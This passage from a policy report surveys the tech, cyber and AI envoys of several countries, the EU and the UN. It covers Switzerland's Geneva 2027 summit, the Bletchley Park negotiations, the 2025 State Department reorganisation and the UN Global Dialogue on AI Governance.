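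The concession was meant to keep the United States in, and the Biden administration did sign the treaty, along with Britain and the EU. The Trump administration looks unlikely to ratify it. If the United States never does, the Europeans will have weakened the text for a country that stayed out, although the same flexibility made it easier for Canada and Japan to sign in February 2025.

The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025 it had not yet met that condition. Even Switzerland, the chair's own country, has been slow. It signed in March 2025, and the government gave its officials until the end of 2026 to draft the necessary changes to Swiss law for public consultation. Parliament will vote only after that.

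### The Geneva summit of 2027

Switzerland will also host the next AI summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, who heads DETEC, had raised the idea at the Paris summit. According to Swissinfo, President Guy Parmelin confirmed it in New Delhi in February 2026, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. The theme in Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity and the trustworthy, safe use of AI. The organisers have not yet said what they want governments to agree on.

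The foreign ministry's role in the summit seems to have shrunk during the planning. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, wanted DETEC and the foreign ministry to organise it jointly. By August 2026 DETEC was leading and the foreign ministry was one of several departments working with it, according to the Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It will accept sponsors, but says their money will not affect the agenda or the political outcome.

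Like France, Switzerland chose someone from outside its diplomatic service as the public face of its summit. Fabiola Gianotti, the government's delegate, is a physicist who ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She coordinates the preparations and has to persuade senior people from governments and companies to attend. Running CERN may have prepared her for this, since its director-general answers to many governments.

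### Estonia

Estonia has split the work between a cyber ambassador and a digital ambassador, who promoted the country's experience of running its government online. Tanel Sepp, who became cyber ambassador in January 2022, told The Record that any country that cares about digitisation and cyber security needs such a position because so many international negotiations are now under way.

The cyber side is older. Helen Popp, the current cyber ambassador, became the ministry's first cyber coordinator in 2013, five years before Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar became its first cyber ambassador. Popp held the coordinator post until 2016. She later handled cyber and digital policy at the embassy in Washington and worked on cyber policy for the EU's diplomatic service and the European Parliament, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker*.

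Nele Leosk, Estonia's digital ambassador from 2020, was a specialist in online government who had worked on reforms in several countries. According to the European University Institute's *Nele Leosk*, she set up Estonia's digital diplomacy and now leads a project on digital partnerships for the European Commission. It is unclear whether anyone took over from her in 2024.

Her post rested on a working digital system that other governments want to copy, which is rare for a country of 1.4 million people. Estonians can vote, file taxes and sign contracts online with a state-issued digital identity. These services rely on X-Road, software that lets public bodies request data from one another securely without storing it all in one central database. Finland and Iceland have adopted X-Road, and Estonian experts helped Ukraine build a similar system. This kind of advice gives Estonian diplomats a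 reason to meet ministers who might otherwise have little business with them.

Estonia now also trains diplomats on AI. In June 2026 about 60 diplomats and officials spent five days at the seventh Tallinn Cyber Diplomacy Summer School, which covered AI governance, cybercrime and international law. People from 121 countries had applied, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn becomes a global meeting point for cyber diplomacy* (2026). The European Commission pays for the school, so it is a cheap source of influence for Estonia. The school is also the closest the cyber post has come to a result on AI, though its effect on any negotiation would be hard to trace. On military AI, Estonia is the only one of these five countries missing from Spain's list of A Coruña supporters.

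### Germany

Germany's foreign ministry appointed its first commissioner for cyber foreign policy in 2013, the year Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. Regine Grienberger, who held the post in the early 2020s, was a career diplomat with a doctorate in agricultural sciences, according to re:publica's conference profile, *Regine Grienberger*. Maria Adebahr succeeded her in 2024. The latest clear public record of Adebahr in the post is the programme of a June 2025 conference, IFSH's *Shaping Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), which lists her as cyber ambassador.

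The ministry has since reorganised. In June 2025 it still had a separate coordination staff for cyber policy. That November its two state secretaries, von Geyr and Kotsch (2025), told employees that a new security department would absorb cyber policy, along with arms control and arms exports. They said the reform was probably the ministry's largest in decades and linked it to an 8 percent cut in staff posts.

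In the German Federal Foreign Office's organisation chart of 21 August 2026, the political director heads the security department, where an ordinary division handles cyber policy and the security aspects of new technologies. AI itself belongs to the department for EU policy and geoeconomics, as a subsection of the division that screens foreign investments and handles economic security. The chart lists no cyber ambassador, so the title may have disappeared in the reform or passed to an official with a different main job.

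The *German Strategy for International Digital Policy*, which the cabinet adopted in February 2024, did not give the cyber ambassador a mandate for AI either. The digital ministry led the drafting of the strategy, which sets out general principles such as helping to shape international standards, keeping data moving securely across borders and reducing risks in technology supply chains. These all matter for AI, but the government relies on its separate AI Strategy for its specific aims on AI. That is one of nine national strategies it links to the international one.

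It is therefore hard to credit Germany's cyber ambassadors with any particular result on AI. The ministry's leaders do take the subject seriously, and they seem to regard it as something every ambassador should know about. When the heads of all 225 German missions met in Berlin in September 2026, the first day focused on AI and other new technologies, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Conference of the Heads of German Missions in Berlin* (2026).

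### Australia

Tobias Feakin became an ambassador several months before Casper Klynge. Australia announced his appointment on 10 November 2016 and expected him to start in January 2017. Denmark can still claim the first tech ambassador because the two men had different jobs. The Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs* (2016) lists Feakin's tasks as leading the government's international work on cyber security, helping neighbouring countries improve their defences and speaking out against state censorship of the internet, but does not include representing Australia to technology companies.

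The government added "critical technology" to the ambassador's title while Feakin was in office, and in April 2021 it published an international strategy for both cyber and critical technology. Critical technologies are those that can greatly affect a country's security or prosperity, such as AI, quantum computing and advanced telecommunications. In practice, cyber security still came first. The Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (2023), which announced Brendan Dowling's appointment six months after the launch of ChatGPT, does not mention AI.

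Dowling left in mid-August 2025 for a senior post at the Department of Home Affairs, and Hugh Watson stood in for about two months, according to iTnews' *Australia's new cyber affairs ambassador sourced from ASD*. Foreign Minister Penny Wong named AI as a foreign policy priority when she appointed Jessica Hunter that October. But the instructions in the Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (2025) are still about the national cyber security strategy and Australia's influence in Southeast Asia and the Pacific.

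Australia has appointed someone from outside the foreign ministry each time. Feakin came from a think tank and Dowling from Home Affairs. Hunter worked in cyber intelligence, with postings to the British and American signals intelligence agencies, GCHQ and the NSA. Her experience is useful for helping Pacific governments respond to cyber attacks, which is part of the job, but less obviously so for negotiating AI rules.

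Other ministers have often spoken for Australia on AI. Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, represented it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, when Dowling was ambassador. Australia endorsed the A Coruña principles in Hunter's first months, though it is unclear whether she or the defence department handled this.

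## Envoys of Britain, the United States, the EU, the UN, Kenya and South Africa

Britain's two representatives for the Bletchley Park summit worked for the prime minister, not the foreign minister, during the three months they spent preparing it. The UN's technology envoy, who prepared the UN's first global meeting on AI, works for the secretary-general. Kenya's envoy is in the president's office, and South Africa's came from a department for women and young people. The American and EU envoys do belong to foreign services, but the American post is inside a large bureau and the EU envoy runs a small branch office.

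| Post | Created | Answers to | Holders | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: prime minister's representatives for the AI Safety Summit | 2023 | Prime minister | Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black | Ended in 2023 |
| Britain: technology envoy to the United States | 2020 | Foreign Office | Joe White, from 2020 | Unclear |
| United States: ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy | 2022 | Deputy secretary of state; since 2025, the under secretary for economic affairs | Nathaniel Fick, 2022–January 2025; Adam Cassady, confirmed August 2026 | Adam Cassady |
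| United States: special envoy for critical and emerging technology | 2023 | Deputy secretary of state (at first) | Seth Center (acting) | Unclear |
| EU: senior envoy for digital to the United States | 2022 | EU delegation in Washington | Gerard de Graaf, from September 2022 | Unclear |
| UN: envoy for digital and emerging technologies | 2021 | Secretary-general | Amandeep Singh Gill, from 2022 | Gill, as of July |
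| Kenya: special envoy on technology | 2023 | President | Philip Thigo, from 2023 | Unclear |
| South Africa: special envoy for technology and AI | 2026 | Minister for women, youth and persons with disabilities | Mariéme Jamme, from 2026 | Mariéme Jamme |

### Britain's representatives at Bletchley Park

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised to host a summit on AI safety that autumn. He had no diplomat for the job, so in August he appointed two outsiders, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. Clifford was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies. Black had been Britain's chief negotiator for the G7 and G20 and was at Oxford on leave from the civil service. They worked with officials in the technology department and had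 under three months to secure an agreement between governments and companies.

Clifford explained how he and Black went about it in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), two days before his appointment ended. The hardest question was what to do about China. They wanted China to attend because it was the second-biggest power in AI, but they did not want it in talks about security testing, so they divided the timetable. On the first day all 28 countries discussed the risks together. On the second day the ministers of all 28, including China's, met under the technology secretary, while Sunak chaired a separate session for the companies, the G7 and three other "like-minded" countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia.

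They also kept the text general. The Bletchley Declaration described "frontier" AI as the most capable general-purpose models and named risks ranging from help with biological weapons to bias. The countries promised to work together on these risks but took on no legal obligations. Clifford had spent much of the summer talking to the Chinese government, and his team spoke to the White House and the US Commerce Department weekly and then daily. The Biden administration was finishing its own executive order on AI, which covered many of the same risks, so signing required little of Washington.

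The declaration left the most divisive questions open, and Clifford listed three of them for the committee. Governments disagreed on whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download, and on whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety problems. Poorer countries also asked what role they would have if a handful of firms in the United States, China and London built all the leading models.

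### What the companies agreed on testing

At Sunak's session, nine of the companies agreed to let governments, including national security agencies, test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The nine were the seven that had already made safety promises to the White House that summer, the French firm Mistral, and Elon Musk's AI company. Their statement was separate from the Bletchley Declaration, which none of the companies signed.

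Clifford said companies could not do this alone because they did not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats, which are largely secret, and because they had a commercial reason to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and Clifford doubted that it would wait as long again.

Britain asked for access to the models in whatever form the public would have, but not for their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If customers would use a model through a chatbot, the testers would too. If customers could retrain it on their own data, the testers needed to try that as well. A model that anyone could download needed testing in full. The companies agreed not to use the testers' questions in later models, because the questions could teach a model what an attacker would want to know.

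Nothing forced the companies to keep their word. "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," Clifford told the committee. But voluntary testing has continued through a change of government in both countries. In June 2026 President Donald Trump, who opposes most AI regulation, signed an order under which developers can give the US government up to 30 days of access before release, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

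Clifford said he left China out because Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so the two sides had little to test together. Aaron Bell, a member of the committee, pointed out that this could change. Clifford's reason is weaker now that Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone in the world can download, and the Bletchley agreement does not cover them.

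The most durable result may be a review of the science of AI risk, loosely modelled on the UN's climate panel. Clifford and Black persuaded the 28 countries to commission it and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The review gave later summits a common set of facts to debate, and Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Campaign groups complained before the summit that it favoured distant catastrophes over present harms. Emran Mian, a senior official who testified beside Clifford, thought the press had exaggerated the split between the two concerns. The organisers had included bias as a topic, and in one demonstration a model gave less ambitious advice when the wording suggested that the person asking was working class.

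Clifford returned to his company that week. When Dawn Butler, another member, asked why he would not stay on at the new AI Safety Institute, he said he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". Mian said the government had not decided who would lead for Britain at later summits. A temporary appointment suited a single meeting, but it meant the two people who had negotiated with China and with the companies left within days of finishing.

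### Britain's envoy in San Francisco

Britain also has a post closer to the Danish model. In 2020 it appointed Joe White, co-founder of the website-building company Moonfruit, as its first technology envoy to the United States. He also ran the consulate in San Francisco as consul general, which gave him staff and legal standing that a purely thematic ambassador lacks. It is unclear who holds the envoy's title now. Britain's best-known work on AI went through the prime minister's office and the technology department, and it is hard to credit the San Francisco post with any particular part of it.

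### The American cyber bureau

The United States went furthest in building a permanent organisation. The State Department set up its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022 to give cyberspace higher priority in American diplomacy, according to *Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. One part dealt with cyber attacks and the conduct of states, another with telecommunications, technical standards and the digital economy, and a third with human rights online. An ambassador-at-large led the bureau and reported to the deputy secretary of state, the department's second-ranking official.

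Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine officer and technology executive, was the first to hold the post. He was best known for confronting Chinese officials about the hacking of American infrastructure. AI was only partly his subject, because Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, had planned from the start to have a separate special envoy for critical and emerging technology, as PubKGroup's *State Dept. to Create Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* noted. The envoy's office opened in January 2023 and covered AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Seth Center ran it as deputy and later acting envoy.

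The department's main result on AI in these years was the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, adopted in March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The members called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that respects human rights, and for help so that developing countries could benefit from it. The resolution is not binding and leaves out military uses. The American mission to the UN led the negotiations in New York, so the two technology offices in Washington deserve only part of the credit.

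### The reorganisation of 2025

Fick left in January 2025, when Trump returned to office. Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025) reported that the department moved the bureau into its economic wing in April. In July the department fired nine to eleven of the bureau's staff. Cybersecurity Dive published the most detailed account, based partly on unnamed sources. The dismissed staff included five of the eight people who handled relations with particular countries and regions. The department also removed the bureau's acting head, Jennifer Bachus.

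It then split up the bureau, moving the cyber security division to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. The department effectively closed the digital freedom office and moved many of its people to the public diplomacy staff. The original bureau kept internet governance, technical standards, the digital economy and foreign cyber aid, but its head now reported to an under secretary, one level lower than before. The department also fired all five civil servants in the office of the envoy for critical and emerging technology, leaving a few career diplomats whose future there was uncertain.

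A spokesperson said many of the affected offices were outdated or duplicated one another. Chris Painter, the department's first cyber coordinator, who served from 2011 to 2017, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical". He expected offices with overlapping subjects to compete, and said foreign governments and companies had liked having one office to deal with. Painter had a stake in the older structure, but the department has since had trouble explaining who does what.

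The US cyber ambassador's post stayed empty for a year and a half. At his Senate hearing in April 2026, Adam Cassady, a telecommunications official, said he would "very, very quickly develop" a position on selling advanced chips to China. A senator told him he would also take over an expanded science and technology brief, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). The Senate confirmed him in August by 51 votes to 47, in a package of about 70 nominees. Nextgov's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026) still described his remit as "not entirely clear", and The Record's *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* questioned how much influence he would have.

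### Who speaks for the State Department on AI

The department's main voice on AI is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, who outranks Cassady. He still held the post in early December 2026, when he flew to New Delhi during trade talks, according to INDIA New England News' *Senior U.S. Economic Diplomat Jacob Helberg Visits India as Trade Negotiations Advance* (2026).

At a Washington think tank in June, Helberg said the US administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). The administration was considering working with other countries on narrower problems, such as cyber attacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided how.

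He has put more effort into supply chains. In December 2025 the department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that have made a non-binding pledge to cooperate on semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same meeting the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. In July the department offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. This is the department's most concrete recent result on AI, and it has little to do with the safety questions the Biden administration worked on.

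In an internal cable of October 2026, the State Department told staff to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). "AI" may therefore disappear from American diplomats' titles less than a year after France added it to its ambassador's.

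### The EU's office in San Francisco

The EU opened its San Francisco office on 1 September 2022, as it was adopting two large laws on technology companies. The Digital Markets Act restrains the biggest platforms from favouring their own services. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and assess the harm they may cause. Feingold (2022), in *Why the European Union is opening a Silicon Valley 'embassy'*, described the office as a channel through which regulators and companies could reach each other.

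The first head, Gerard de Graaf, knew both laws unusually well. He had been the director responsible for them at the European Commission, according to *Gerard de Graaf* (2022), a biography from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Casper Klynge had often needed to tell executives that he was not the person who fined them, but de Graaf could explain what the rules meant and why the EU had written them that way, which gave company lawyers a good reason to see him.

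De Graaf could not change the rules or grant exceptions, however. The Commission's departments in Brussels investigate companies and set the fines. His office, which had five people in early 2023, comes under the EU's delegation in Washington. Wanat (2023), in *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech*, noted the difficulty of his having to explain Europe's regulation to Silicon Valley while helping European start-ups that wanted investment from it.

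AI has since become a larger part of the work. Joanna Smolinska, the deputy head since the office opened, deals with AI policy and regulation, according to INSEAD's *Joanna Smolinska*. The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from 2024, and in 2025 most of the large American developers signed a voluntary code on how to comply with it, though Meta refused. The Commission's AI Office in Brussels ran that process, so the San Francisco team at most helped people understand it.

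The office's political work has also become harder. It was meant to support the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, whose last meeting under President Biden was in April 2024. In April 2026, Helberg told an audience in Brussels that EU rules were driving American companies away and that Europe was falling behind in technology. The EU then postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, so the head of the office now has to explain rules that the EU is still rewriting. It is unclear who holds that post, or whether de Graaf has left.

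### Amandeep Singh Gill and the UN process

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appointed Amandeep Singh Gill as his envoy on technology in June 2022. Gill is a former Indian diplomat who had chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons. He represents no country and has no vote, so he works by preparing proposals that governments may or may not adopt.

The first was an advisory body of 39 experts from governments, companies and universities, which Guterres set up in October 2023 and Gill's office supported. Its recommendations in September 2024 included an international scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a fund for poorer countries. It did not call for a new international agency with powers to enforce rules. Days later, governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact. They agreed on the details almost a year later, in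 a resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The scientific panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its first report, the panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lag behind. The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought these would politicise the evidence.

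### What the Geneva dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reported. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. Estonia's co-chair was Rein Tammsaar, its ambassador in New York, rather than its cyber ambassador.

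The outcome was a summary by the two chairs, not a declaration negotiated by governments. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs saw agreement that AI has both promise and risks; that countries are divided by their access to computing power, data and skills; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the development and use of AI; and that no government or company can govern AI alone. Hardly any government would object to these points, which limits their value.

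In the consultations beforehand, which drew about 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put "capacity-building" first, meaning help for countries to build and run AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. Campaigners wanted the chairs to include outright bans, for instance on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, but none of the four areas of agreement contains a ban.

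The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. This was a low-level delegation for the country with most of the world's AI computing power. China was more active, though partly outside this event. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and wants to host.

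Tanner and colleagues reported that policy experts were divided at a private meeting two weeks after the Geneva dialogue. Several thought the dialogue was the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI policy, while others found the discussion abstract. The main argument for the dialogue is its wider attendance, since the Bletchley summit included only 28 countries and left out most poorer ones.

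The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology and in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it, and the panel will have a new report ready. This dialogue could be the last, since the General Assembly has so far provided for only two, although it has given the panel three years. Gill may also be replaced, since Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026 and the next secretary-general can choose another envoy.

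### Kenya and South Africa

President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as Kenya's special envoy on technology in 2023. The post is in the president's office, which gives the envoy direct access to Ruto, who attends the summits. Thigo was also one of the 39 members of the UN advisory body and helped write the proposals that led to the panel and the dialogue. This shared work is his clearest result on AI. Kenya has been more visible in AI diplomacy than most countries at its income level. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in November 2024 it was the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes. It is unclear whether Thigo is still in the post.

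South Africa's special envoy for technology and AI, Mariéme Jamme, has a much weaker position. Her role is honorary and "non-executive", so she advises and represents but does not run anything. The Department of Women, Youth and Persons with Disabilities announced her appointment at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, according to ITWeb's *SA appoints special envoy for AI and tech* (2026). Jamme founded iamtheCODE, an organisation that teaches computing and AI skills to women and girls in nearly 90 countries.

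Jamme's formal mandate is to represent South Africa globally on technology diplomacy, responsible AI governance and digital inclusion, and to deal with governments, international bodies, investors and companies. But Sindisiwe Chikunga, the minister who announced the appointment, does not run South Africa's foreign policy or its technology policy, so a foreign government that wants to negotiate on AI will still have to go to the ministries that do. Jamme is more likely to be useful in raising money and finding partners for training, which is work she already knows. She has held the title for only a few months and has no public results on AI yet.
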